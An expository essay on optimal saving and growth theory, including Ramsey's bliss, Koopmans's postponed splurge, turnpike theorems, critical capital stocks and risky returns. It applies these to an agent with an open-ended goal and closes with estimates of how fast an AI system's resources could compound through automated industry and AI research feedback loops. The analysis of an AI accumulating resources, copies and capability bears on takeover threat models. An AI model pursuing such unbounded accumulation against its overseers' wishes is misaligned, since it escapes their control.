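Ramsey also considered a person who lives for a fixed number of years and wants to leave a certain amount to heirs. If the bequest is larger than the person's starting capital and life is short, the person saves throughout. If life is long, the person saves at first, "subsequently splashing". Ramsey added that someone with a finite life saves less than someone who lives forever. The logarithmic agent above leaves no bequest, so it spends down its capital throughout a short horizon, but over a long one it saves first and spends down later.

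The total capital held by many such agents need not grow. Ramsey imagined a class of people who all save when young and spend everything before they die. If their births are evenly spread over time, some are always building up capital while others run theirs down, and the class as a whole holds a constant amount.

Koopmans warned against giving a planner an end date merely to make the calculation work. If the planner ignores everything after a century, the optimal plan concentrates consumption near the end of the century and runs down the capital. He called this irrational and arbitrary, and it is for a society that expects to continue. But the same plan is best for an agent whose goal ends on that date.

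### Long horizons and turnpike theorems

If an agent discounts the future, a distant end date hardly affects what it does now. A logarithmic agent with a discount rate of 2 per cent and no end date uses 2 per cent of its stock a year. It uses 2.04 per cent if the end date is 200 years away, 2.3 per cent if it is 100 years away and 3.2 per cent if it is 50 years away. For about the first 300 years, an agent with a 500-year horizon therefore uses its stock at almost the same rate as one with no end date.

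This is an instance of a general pattern that *turnpike theorems* describe. Trélat and Zuazua (2025) state in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* that, in a wide class of long-horizon problems, the best path spends most of its time near a steady state, wherever it begins and ends. The name is an analogy with a long journey on which the driver goes out of the way to join a fast road and leaves it only near the destination. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) traces the idea to Ramsey and John von Neumann, and the name to the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow. It also discusses exceptions. In some problems the steady state depends on the starting point, and in others no single steady state attracts every best path.

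With a constant return, the stock keeps growing and has no steady level, but the agent uses a nearly steady share of it. The effect of the end date on that share shrinks exponentially with the time remaining. So if the agent discounts, an observer can predict the near future without knowing the exact end date, as long as it is far off. Without discounting, the share is one divided by the time remaining, 1/(T − t), which is 1 per cent with 100 years left and 0.1 per cent with 1,000. The share used now keeps falling as the horizon lengthens, and if the horizon is infinite, under the formula the agent uses nothing.

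### No end date and no discounting

The difficulty also arises without compounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example, which it attributes to the mathematician David Gale, of infinitely many generations sharing a cake that never spoils or grows. The more cake a generation has, the less it gains from an extra slice, so moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less always increases the total benefit. The ideal would therefore be equal shares, but dividing a finite cake equally among infinitely many generations leaves each with nothing, which is the worst division.

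An agent with logarithmic value and a constant return divides its present stock among all future years, and each part grows until the agent uses it. Because value is logarithmic, this growth adds the same amount to a given year's value however the stock is divided. The agent therefore only has to choose how to divide the present stock, which is the same problem as dividing Gale's cake.

Suppose the agent uses 2 per cent of its stock each year. If it uses 1 per cent instead, it gets less value in each of the first 69 years, and its total stays lower until about year 139. After that, its total is higher by a margin that grows without limit. Using half a per cent overtakes using 1 per cent in the same way, but later. For any plan, another that postpones use further eventually gives a higher total, so no plan is best. Potužák describes this as the postponement of all income to infinity, because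 compound interest can expand later consumption beyond all limits.

### Ramsey's escape through bliss

Ramsey refused to solve the problem by discounting, so he looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from bliss, his upper limit on enjoyment. If the community approaches bliss fast enough, this total is finite even over an infinite future, so it can be minimized.

The amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the present shortfall from bliss. In Ramsey's illustration, a family gets 3 units of enjoyment from spending £200 a year, 5 from £500 and 8 from £5,000, which is bliss. With an income of £500, it should spend about £200 and save about £300. Spending £200 leaves it 5 units short of bliss, and an extra pound is worth about a sixtieth of a unit, so 300 multiplied by a sixtieth gives the shortfall of 5.

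Keynes's verbal proof shows why. If the family is saving £300 a year and spends one pound more, it delays its whole progress towards bliss by a three-hundredth of a year. It gets that much less time at 8 units and that much more at 3, so it loses 5/300, or one-sixtieth, of a unit, which equals the value of the extra pound.

Ramsey admitted that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The rule does not depend on the interest rate as long as the rate is above zero, so the family should save £300 out of £500 whether it earns 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

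If the return is constant and the curvature θ is above 1, so that value has an upper limit, an agent that follows the rule and does not discount the future reinvests a share 1/θ of its income. That share is half at a curvature of 2 and 91 per cent at 1.1. At a curvature of 1 it reaches 100 per cent, and the method no longer works. Value is then logarithmic and has no upper limit, so an agent whose stock can grow for ever has no bliss to approach.

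But Ramsey allowed for two sources of bliss. A community may reach the greatest enjoyment it could conceive of, or it may reach a point where more capital no longer raises its income. The second possibility gives even an agent with unlimited logarithmic value a highest rate of enjoyment. Ramsey's rule then takes a simple form:

amount reinvested/amount used = ln(highest possible use/present use)

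When the agent's use is a thousandth of the highest possible, it reinvests 6.9 units for every unit it uses, or 87 per cent of its income. At a millionth it reinvests 93 per cent, and at half it reinvests 41 per cent. Raising the highest possible use brings the agent closer to postponing all use, but only slowly.

### Koopmans's smallest workable discount rate

Bliss is a strong assumption, and economists later found that a weaker one was enough. In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965), Koopmans studied an economy in which the population grows steadily and extra capital per person adds less and less output. Such an economy has a maximum consumption per person that it can sustain for ever, which economists call the *golden rule* level. Koopmans measured shortfalls from that level instead of from bliss.

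Koopmans then tried different discount rates on the value of consumption per person, including negative ones, which give later generations more weight than earlier ones. He found that zero, which weights all generations equally, is the smallest rate for which a best path exists, and he called this a "close escape for virtue". With any negative rate, it is always better to wait a little longer before enjoying the benefits of earlier sacrifices.

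This way out fails if each person, rather than each generation, counts equally, because larger generations then get more weight. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans gave the example of a population that grows by 3 per cent a year. A best path then exists only if the discount rate is at least 3 per cent.

Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains what goes wrong at lower rates. A society that builds up extra capital can run it down later in a burst of consumption. The later the burst comes, the more people will share in it, so waiting always increases its value and the burst never happens. Koopmans named this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. An upper limit on consumption per person doesn't prevent endless postponement if the population grows without limit. The same would apply to an agent that valued each of its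 copies equally and could keep making more.

### The overtaking criterion

Many undiscounted plans have an infinite total value, so comparing totals cannot show which is better. Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing running totals instead. A plan is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower. Economists call this the *overtaking criterion*. A plan is best if it is at least as good as every other possible plan.

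The earlier comparison between using 2 per cent and 1 per cent of the stock was of this kind. The criterion ranks 1 per cent above 2 per cent, but it can't identify a best share when each share loses to a smaller one. It also can't rank some pairs of plans, for instance when their running totals overtake each other for ever. Shiell notes that this does little harm in Koopmans's model if welfare isn't weighted by population size, because any path the criterion can't rank there is infinitely worse than any path it can.

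A natural way to find the best endless plan is to solve the problem for longer and longer horizons and take the limit of the solutions. Cai and Nitta prove in *Treating the Future Equally* that, under two conditions, this limit is best by the overtaking criterion. The economy in their model cannot maintain a stock above a certain size. For the logarithmic agent with a constant return and no such ceiling, the limit is to use nothing at any date, which is worse than every plan with some use in every year.

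### Whether the fault lies in the model or the goal

Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future places mathematical limits on ethical thought. One participant in the discussion, published with the paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, accepted the mathematics but denied that it could settle what people prefer. The participant pointed out that if the economy had also been following its best plan since an infinitely distant past, positive discount rates would be impossible as well as negative ones, leaving only a rate of zero. By Koopmans's reasoning, people would then have no choice about how patient to be.

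That objection seems right. An agent without a best plan still has preferences, and in the example they are consistent. It prefers using 1 per cent to 2, and half a per cent to 1, and the series has no end. There is, however, some evidence against the goal in a result by Koopmans and Peter Diamond. They showed that no numerical scale for endless streams of value can give all generations equal weight if it also meets two modest requirements. The scale must rise whenever one generation gains and none loses, and it must not jump when the stream changes only slightly. An undiscounted agent must therefore do without such a scale, although it can still compare many pairs of plans.

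If the agent reconsidered its plan every year and always switched to a better one, it might never use any of its resources, which is the worst result by its own standard. To get any value, it has to settle on a plan that it knows it could improve.

Changing the goal can remove the problem. Shiell rules out any plan in which consumption ever falls, so no one has a reason to save for a splurge. A best path then exists, but more consumption is no longer always better. That may be a good proposal for a society deciding what to aim for, and Koopmans recommended testing goals by what they would make people do. But changing the goal doesn't help predict how an agent that already has the original goal will behave.

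For prediction, the model is more at fault. A logarithmic agent postpones use forever only if the return never falls, the future never ends and the agent is certain to be there to enjoy it. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) keeps the constant return but caps resources. In its model, very patient agents prioritise investment, reach the largest possible stock in a finite time and then consume at a steady rate. A logarithmic agent that does not discount the future, starts at a millionth of its highest possible use and increases its use by 10 per cent a year would still take about 138 years to reach that maximum.

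## How the productivity of reinvestment sustains or ends growth

The argument for exponential growth assumed that reinvested resources earn the same return however large the stock becomes. If the return falls as the stock grows, growth can end even for a very patient agent. If the return rises, growth can speed up, or depend on how much the agent starts with.

People use "diminishing returns" for two things that affect growth differently. The first concerns the agent's goal: a farmer may enjoy each extra sack of grain less than the last, and will then build up the farm more slowly. The second is a fact about the world. Each extra sack of seed may yield less than the last because the good land has run out, which lowers the reward for planting until, at some point, planting more is no longer worth the wait.

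The Keynes–Ramsey rule, g = (r − ρ)/θ, has separate terms for the curvature of the goal, θ, and the return on reinvestment, r. When the return depends on the size of the stock, g is the growth rate of use and r is the *marginal return*, which is what the last unit reinvested earns after wear. Use stops growing once this return, a property of the world, has fallen to ρ. As before, curvature affects only the speed of growth.

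### Falling returns and the final stock

David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans each published a version of the standard model of falling returns in 1965. In the model, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, and capital wears out at a steady rate. The capital stock grows until the output added by the last unit just covers its wear plus the discount rate, then stays constant.

Suppose a stock of W produces √W units a year and 5 per cent of it wears out each year. The last unit then adds 1/(2√W) to yearly output, so growth stops when

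1/(2√W) = ρ + 0.05

An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent stops building up its stock at about 69, and one with a discount rate of 5 per cent stops at 25. The table shows how fast a logarithmic agent's use would be rising or falling at various stock sizes.

| Stock | Marginal return after wear | Growth of use, ρ = 1% | Growth of use, ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 19% | 15% |
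| 25 | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| 69 | 1% | 0% | −4% |
| 100 | 0% | −1% | −5% |

At a stock of 1, both agents grow extremely fast, and the difference in patience has little effect. Patience has more effect on the stock at which they stop growing. It raises the amount they can use each year but doesn't make growth last. The more patient agent ends up with 2.8 times the other's stock but can use only 30 per cent more each year (4.86 units against 3.75), because much of the extra output goes on replacing what wears out.

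An agent that didn't discount would stop at 100, the golden rule level for this example, and use 5 units a year. Koopmans proved that an undiscounted best path approaches that level steadily, whether the stock starts below or above it. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* shows that the golden rule limits other agents too. If an agent's best path settles at some stock, that stock is no larger than the smallest one that gives the highest sustainable use. This holds for any curvature, and even if returns rise over part of the range.

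A logarithmic agent and an agent with a curvature of 2 end at the same stock if they have the same discount rate, but the second agent takes longer to get there. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, both approach a stock of 69. Near that level, the logarithmic agent closes half of the remaining gap about every 17 years, and the other agent does so about every 25 years.

Because use is constant at the end, the final marginal return equals the agent's discount rate, so an observer who could measure that return would know how patient the agent was. A growing agent's return also reflects its curvature and its growth rate. In the discussion of Koopmans's paper, one participant pointed out that without discounting, the interest rate on the best path depends only on the natural rate of growth, not on anyone's preferences. In the example, which has no outside source of growth, that rate is zero.

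Even if nothing wore out, the agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent would still stop growing, though only at a stock of 2,500. An agent that didn't discount would have reason to keep growing, but its growth wouldn't be exponential. Even if it reinvested all its output, it would take two years to grow from 1 unit to 4 and four years to grow from 4 to 16. Each further quadrupling would take twice as long as the one before.

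### Growth that fades while the agent reinvests a fixed share

One version of the problem has an exact solution that an agent could follow with very little information. William Brock and Leonard Mirman published the first model of optimal growth with unpredictable shocks in 1972. In the version in *The Brock-Mirman Stochastic Growth Model*, value is logarithmic and each period's output is A × W^α, where W is the amount the agent reinvested in the previous period and A is productivity, which varies by chance. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α means that returns fall faster. The whole stock wears out each period, so the agent has only its output to divide between use and reinvestment.

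The best plan is to reinvest a fixed share of output:

share reinvested = α × γ

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next period's value relative to this one's. With an α of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the share is 47.5 per cent.

Suppose the agent always reinvests a share s of its output, and write Y for this period's output and Y′ for the next period's. Holding back one more unit reduces value now by 1/((1 − s)Y). It adds αY′/(sY) units to next period's output, each worth 1/((1 − s)Y′), and the agent multiplies this gain by γ. Next period's output cancels, so luck with productivity doesn't affect the choice. The loss equals the gain when s = αγ. If returns don't fall at all, α is 1 and s equals γ, so the agent reinvests 95 per cent of its output.

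Growth then slows steadily. With an α of 0.5 and steady productivity, the number of doublings left before the stock reaches its final level halves every period. An agent that starts ten doublings short gains five in the first period, two and a half in the second and one and a quarter in the third, while reinvesting 47.5 per cent of its output throughout. So an agent that keeps reinvesting at a high rate may still be close to the end of its growth, because the same rate of reinvestment produces less and less growth.

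More patience has little effect here. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the reinvested share from 47.5 to 49.5 per cent and the final stock by about 9 per cent. The agent never reinvests more than a share α, however patient it is.

A learning system may not find this rule, even if its rewards match the model exactly. In *Learning from zero*, Shi (2022) gives a reinforcement-learning agent a problem with the same logarithmic value and the same kind of production. The agent doesn't know its reward function or how production works, so it has to discover both by trying different amounts of saving. It adapts when the economy changes, but Shi notes that it may not learn the best plan, mainly because it never stops exploring. Agents that explore to different degrees also end up behaving differently in the same environment.

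### What it takes for growth to last

The Cass–Koopmans model assumes that the marginal return eventually falls below any positive discount rate. Output per person therefore stops growing unless technology improves for reasons outside the model, a result that Jones and Manuelli (1990) call a "startling conclusion" in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*. But many countries have grown for a very long time, so economists in the 1980s looked for ways growth could sustain itself.

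Jones and Manuelli's answer is that diminishing returns require the marginal return to fall, but not to fall to zero. If it levels off above the discount rate, the agent always has a reason to reinvest, and growth never ends. When time comes in separate periods, their condition is

γ × (1 + b − wear) > 1

where b is the output that an extra unit still adds when the stock is extremely large. In continuous time, it becomes b − wear > ρ.

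Suppose that output in the earlier example is √W + 0.08W instead of √W. Wear is still 5 per cent, so the marginal return falls towards 3 per cent but never below it. An agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent stops growing when its stock reaches 625. An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent and logarithmic value keeps growing, at a rate that falls towards 2 per cent a year. In the earlier example patience only raised the final level, but here it determines whether growth ends.

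Curvature still doesn't determine whether growth lasts. At a curvature of 2, the patient agent's growth would settle at 1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, but it would also last for ever. Jones and Manuelli found the same in general for goals with a constant curvature.

Whether a return can be sustained depends on the inputs used to produce more resources. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, divides inputs into those that people can accumulate, such as machines and skills, and those in fixed supply, such as land. Endless growth is possible if people can make a "core" of capital goods with constant returns and without using any fixed input, directly or indirectly, even if other goods depend on land.

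Rebelo's basic model has one sector that makes capital from capital alone and another that makes consumer goods from capital and land. Because land is fixed, doubling the capital in the second sector less than doubles its output. Suppose that output rises by 41 per cent, the return in the first sector is 10 per cent a year after wear, and the discount rate is 2 per cent. If value is logarithmic in consumption, capital grows at 8 per cent a year and consumption at 4 per cent. Capital would also grow at 8 per cent if land played no part.

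The scarcity of land doesn't affect capital growth here because land is needed only to make consumer goods, not capital. Each doubling of capital multiplies the output of consumer goods by only about 1.4. For an agent with logarithmic utility, this halves the value of every doubling, now and later, so its choices don't change. If making capital also required land, the return on capital would fall as capital built up, and growth would end once the return reached the discount rate. Predicting whether an agent will keep growing therefore requires knowing whether a bottleneck limits how it uses its resources or how it gets more of them.

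Rebelo also shows that sustained growth does not require constant returns to each input separately. Suppose output depends equally on machines and skill, so that doubling one without the other raises it by 41 per cent. Returns would fall if an agent added only machines, but doubling both inputs would double output, and the two could grow together for ever. Falling returns to one input therefore do not show that growth will end, because the agent may be able to increase the other inputs at the same rate.

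With constant returns, anything that permanently lowers the return also permanently lowers growth, as Rebelo shows using taxes. Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.15 units a year, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year and the discount rate is 2 per cent, so that a logarithmic agent grows at 8 per cent. Under a 50 per cent tax on investment, the agent must give up 1.5 units for every unit of capital it adds, so its return falls from 10 to 5 per cent and its growth rate from 8 to 3 per cent. A constant tax on use does not affect growth, because it raises the price of use by the same proportion now and later. In the example with output of √W and a discount rate of 1 per cent, growth ends with or without the investment tax, but the tax cuts the final stock from 69 to 31.

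In the simplest model of this kind, output is proportional to capital. Rebelo acknowledged that economists usually dismissed this model because it seemed to have no place for labour or land, but he argued that it captures the main features of a wider class of models that include them. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but those models need a core of capital goods that can be produced without fixed inputs, even indirectly, which is a demanding condition. If machines are made of ore, run on energy or need people to install them, production depends indirectly on fixed inputs, and the return should fall once those inputs become scarce. Constant returns are more plausible for a period of growth than for all future growth, and how long that period lasts depends partly on physical limits.

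### Rising returns and accelerating growth

Returns can also rise as the stock grows, for instance because a larger operation can afford better tools or because knowledge gained in one place is useful in many others. Rebelo contrasts his model of steady growth with Paul Romer's 1986 model, in which increasing returns make growth accelerate.

Suppose an agent reinvests everything and its return doubles every time its stock doubles. If the return starts at 10 per cent a year, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the stock would become infinite after ten years. A much weaker effect would also make the stock infinite in a finite time. If each doubling of the stock raised the return by only a tenth, from 10 per cent to 11 and then to 12.1, the first doubling would take 6.6 years and each later one about 9 per cent less time than the one before. The stock would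 become infinite after about 73 years.

No real stock can become infinite, so the return must eventually stop rising. If it then stays level, growth becomes exponential. If it falls, growth slows and may end. An observer who has seen only the accelerating phase cannot tell which will happen.

### The critical stock

When returns rise at first and fall later, an agent's starting stock can determine whether it grows at all. Suppose that a logarithmic agent can store its resources, which earns nothing, or pay 100 units once for a plant in which everything it has left earns 10 per cent a year. An agent with fewer than 100 units cannot buy the plant. One with slightly more than 100 can, but it would have almost nothing left to start from. Comparing the total value of the two plans shows that buying is better when

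ln(W/(W − 100)) < 0.10/ρ

With a discount rate of 5 per cent, buying the plant is worthwhile only for an agent with more than about 116 units. An agent with 110 units does better to leave the plant alone and use 5 per cent of its store each year, so its holdings dwindle towards nothing. An agent with the same goal, patience and opportunities but 120 units buys the plant, which leaves it with 20, and its holdings then grow at 5 per cent a year for ever. They take about 36 years to get back to 120.

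Economists call such a threshold a *critical capital stock*, or a Skiba point. Colin Clark found one in 1971 while studying renewable resources such as fisheries. A. K. Skiba suggested in 1978 that economies could have one too, and Dechert and Nishimura proved it in 1983 for a certain range of discount rates. Production in their model is S-shaped, with returns that rise while the stock is small and fall once it is large. *Monotonicity and Continuity of the Critical Capital Stock in the Dechert-Nishimura Model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2011) restates their result that the best path runs down to zero from any stock below the critical one and leads to a positive final stock from any stock above it. Growth stops at that final stock because returns have fallen.

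They also prove that greater patience lowers the critical stock or leaves it unchanged. In the plant example, the critical stock is about 140 at a discount rate of 8 per cent and about 101 at 2 per cent. It changes smoothly with patience, so a slight change in the discount rate reverses the long-run outcome only for an agent whose stock was already very close to the critical level.

*Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model with a convex-concave production function* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2019) extends the analysis to continuous time and logarithmic value. In its numerical example, the marginal return is 0.1 per cent on the first unit, rises to a peak of 16.3 per cent and then falls towards zero. An agent with a discount rate below 0.1 per cent moves towards the high final stock from any starting point, because even the first unit is worth reinvesting. An agent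 with a discount rate above 16.3 per cent always runs its stock down, because the return on every unit is below its discount rate. For discount rates between these two values, the outcome can depend on the agent's starting stock.

In this example, curvature can affect the direction of growth as well as its speed. The average return (output divided by the whole stock) never exceeds 12.6 per cent. At discount rates up to that level, there is always a stock from which growth is best. Between 12.6 and 16.3 per cent, whether such a stock exists depends on curvature. At a curvature of 0.7, the high final stock remains worth keeping up to 16.3 per cent. At 0.3, the agent gives it up at a lower discount rate and runs everything down, wherever it starts. Running down the stock gives a burst of high use followed by very little, and an agent with lower curvature minds this unevenness less.

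Critical stocks also depend on the agent being unable to borrow. *A utility maximization problem with state constraint and non-concave technology* (2014) studies an economy in which returns fall, then rise, then fall again, and capital can never be negative. Without that restriction, the paper argues, every agent could obtain enough resources to exploit the rising returns in full, and only returns at large stocks would matter in the long run. In the example of the plant, an agent with 90 units could borrow 50, buy the plant and have 40 left to invest. The agent would still need a lender who believed it would repay and who charged less than the plant earns.

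Rising returns are common at small scales. Akao and colleagues mention infrastructure, which requires a large investment before it is of much use, and animal populations that reproduce poorly when they are small. A threshold is therefore most likely to matter to an agent that starts with little. If such an agent runs down its resources, that is weak evidence about its goal, because it might have built them up if it had started with somewhat more or had a loan.

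### Risky returns

A return that varies from year to year slows growth even if its average stays the same. Suppose the return is equally likely to be a gain of 40 per cent or a loss of 20 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, but a stock that has one good year and one bad one grows by a factor of 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 over the two years, or about 5.8 per cent a year.

Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton published companion papers on spending under risky returns in 1969. Samuelson divided time into separate periods and Merton treated it as continuous. In Merton's version, a logarithmic agent with an infinite horizon still uses a share ρ of its stock each year, but its growth suffers, because the typical growth rate falls by half the variance of the return:

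typical growth rate = average return − ρ − (volatility)²/2

Volatility here is the standard deviation of the yearly return, which measures how far the return usually strays from its average. If the average return is 10 per cent, the discount rate 2 per cent and the volatility 30 per cent, the last term is 4.5 per cent, so the stock typically grows at 3.5 per cent a year and doubles in about 20 years. If the 10 per cent return were safe, the stock would grow at 8 per cent a year and double in less than nine years.

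The average over all possible outcomes still grows at 8 per cent, but a few very lucky outcomes account for most of that average. After a century, the average stock is about 3,000 times its starting size, while the median is only 33 times. The agent has about a 7 per cent chance of doing at least as well as the average, and about a 12 per cent chance of ending up with less than it started with. If the volatility were above 40 per cent, the median stock would shrink while the average kept growing at 8 per cent.

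At other curvatures, risk also changes how much the agent uses. An agent with a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent would use 6 per cent of its stock a year if the 10 per cent return were safe. With a volatility of 30 per cent, it uses only 1.5 per cent, as a precaution against bad years. This cut exactly offsets the drag of volatility on growth, so the stock typically grows at 4 per cent a year in both cases. With the same volatility, an agent with a curvature of 0.5 and a discount rate of 7 per cent raises the share it uses from 4 to about 6 per cent, because it finds a risky investment less attractive than a safe one with the same average return. Its typical growth falls from 6 per cent a year to about −0.75 per cent.

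These figures assume that the agent must put everything into one risky venture. If it can also earn a safe 2 per cent, then under Merton's solution a logarithmic agent puts a share of its stock into the venture equal to the extra average return divided by the variance. At a volatility of 30 per cent, that share is 89 per cent, and holding the rest safely makes little difference to growth. At 60 per cent, an agent with everything in the venture would typically shrink by 10 per cent a year, while one that keeps 78 per cent of its stock safe can grow by about 0.9 per cent. Spreading the stock over several ventures can help much more. Nine equal and independent ventures, each with a volatility of 30 per cent, have a combined volatility of 10 per cent if the agent keeps rebalancing them, and typical growth rises from 3.5 to 7.5 per cent.

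## Estimates of how fast an AI system's resources could compound

The examples so far have mostly used a return of 10 per cent a year. Recent estimates for a fully automated economy range from about 45 to 200 per cent a year, with doubling times from 18 months down to four. At such returns, an agent's patience matters much less. The estimates assume that AI can do all the work people do, including physical work, and they describe a whole economy, not what one agent could earn.

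### Machines that make machines

Today, building many more factories would achieve little because there would be no one to staff them. If robots and computers replaced workers, an economy could make every input it needs, and its growth would depend on how fast its equipment could produce more equipment. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that speed in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). He uses US government tables showing what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

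The method goes back to John von Neumann. It finds the mix of industries that grows fastest when every product expands at the same rate and all output is reinvested. Machinery makes up 17 per cent of output in that mix, compared with 1 per cent today. Because nothing is consumed, the economy's growth rate equals the return, r. Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds costs one at a time.

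| Costs included | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed round the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 61% | 85% | 138% |
| Robots and computing | 56% | 79% | 126% |
| Dearer mining and energy | 51% | 70% | 120% |
| Delays in delivery and building | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| *Doubling time at that return* | *1.5 years* | *1.2 years* | *9 months* |
| *Growth if some output goes to use* | *23%* | *32%* | *57%* |

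The last row applies the Keynes–Ramsey rule, and its figures match a discount rate of 10 per cent and a curvature of 1.5. An agent with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 2 per cent would grow at 57 per cent a year in the middle column. Binder notes that a doubling time of about a year agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including the one in *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought.

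These figures assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which suit an economy where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets the methods change. An automated economy could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older techniques that used more labour and less equipment. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a return of 100 to 200 per cent a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

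Delays matter more at these speeds. Suppose machines produce new machines at a rate k, and each new machine takes τ years to build and install. The growth rate then satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of half a year and a k of 100 per cent, growth is 70 per cent a year. Raising k to 200 per cent increases growth to 113 per cent, and raising it to 1,000 per cent increases growth to only 265 per cent. Once the delay is longer than about 1.4 doubling times, a 1 per cent cut in the delay raises growth more than a 1 per cent increase in k.

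### Bottlenecks in physical growth

The present economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest way to reach the right mix without letting consumption fall, using energy production to measure the size of the economy. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, energy production takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Reinvesting 30 per cent lengthens the first doubling to 5.3 years, while reinvesting as much as possible shortens it only to 4.1 years. So early on, a very patient owner gains little over a moderately patient one, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

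Energy is the tightest constraint later on. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how long an industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment. For electricity from today's solar panels, this takes about 1.6 years, and an economy that relied on them could grow by only 48 per cent a year. Panels designed to last one year instead of 25 would need much less material. Allowing for decades of engineering progress, Binder estimates that a solar power system could double in ten days to a month. This estimate covers only energy, and he thinks robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, could slow growth in the rest of the economy.

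In comments on an earlier posting, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, one reader argued that chip production has such long lead times that it could become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that a larger chip industry could make up for the delays, but he had not investigated this in detail. This is the weakest part of his estimate, since spending more on a complex industry may not make it grow faster. Another reader asked who would buy all the output. Demand could limit growth in an economy that serves consumers, but an agent with an open-ended goal could use the output itself.

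Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This assumes that workers can switch tasks easily. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected more broadly that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence of how productive machines are, but they cannot show whether AI will replace all labour or whether governments will allow it.

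### Reinvestment in AI research

An AI system could also use its resources to make better AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much capability an AI gains by using its existing capability to improve itself. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours asks a version of this question that researchers can measure, which is whether doubling research effort while the number of chips stays the same at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, whose work leads to the next doubling. Based on past research, 80,000 Hours concludes that there is a good chance it does, though it might not.

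*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate of 1.25 for software, where anything above 1 means yes. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency S depends on research input and on how much progress researchers have already made:

growth rate of S ∝ (research input)^0.4 × S^(−0.32)

The first exponent is below 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, and the second is negative because discoveries become harder to find. Dividing 0.4 by 0.32 gives 1.25. If AI does the research and its input rises in proportion to S, the exponents add up to 0.08, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 6 per cent. If growth starts at *GATE*'s figure of 70 per cent a year, the first doubling would take a little under a year and the tenth about seven months.

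A modest change in the assumptions turns this acceleration into a slowdown. The exponent of 0.4 applies to research work, but *GATE* uses an exponent of 0.14 for spending because it assumes that each extra unit of money buys less research work than the last. If spending rose in proportion to efficiency, each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 12 per cent, and the tenth doubling would take more than three years.

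Researchers also need computing power for experiments. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* says that in some economic models, research depends only on spending on items such as laboratory equipment, so automating the researchers would change nothing. The speaker finds this too extreme, but also criticises models of *GATE*'s type for setting no hard limit on how much research can be done in parallel.

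For a case in between, suppose that research work accounts for a share a of progress and experiments for the rest, and that only the amount of work can rise. The figure of 1.25 then becomes 1.25 × a, which is above 1 only if a is more than 80 per cent, so the feedback would not sustain itself if experiments accounted for a fifth of progress or more. Better algorithms may also mean that experiments need less computing power, which would weaken the bottleneck. With an estimate so close to 1, the evidence doesn't settle whether software progress alone would speed up.

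More chips could keep progress going even if software research slowed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, through better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. *GATE* cites a much higher figure for research on chips, about 5.2, but new chips take longer to reach users than new software. The gains are also finite. By default, *GATE* lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, or about 13 doublings. *GATE* calls this limit highly speculative and allows a range from 50 to 100 million times, or about 6 to 27 doublings.

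### Growth models that choose how much to reinvest

*GATE* also calculates how much to reinvest. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on chips and software to maximise the discounted value from consumption. As AI takes over more tasks, the economy can build up labour the way it builds up machinery, and the model moves towards the constant returns that Rebelo studied.

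Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, compared with commitments of $500 billion for projects such as OpenAI's Stargate. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast on the model, were startled that its default scenario has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027. That scenario assumes the world follows the planner's investment path, which it has not done.

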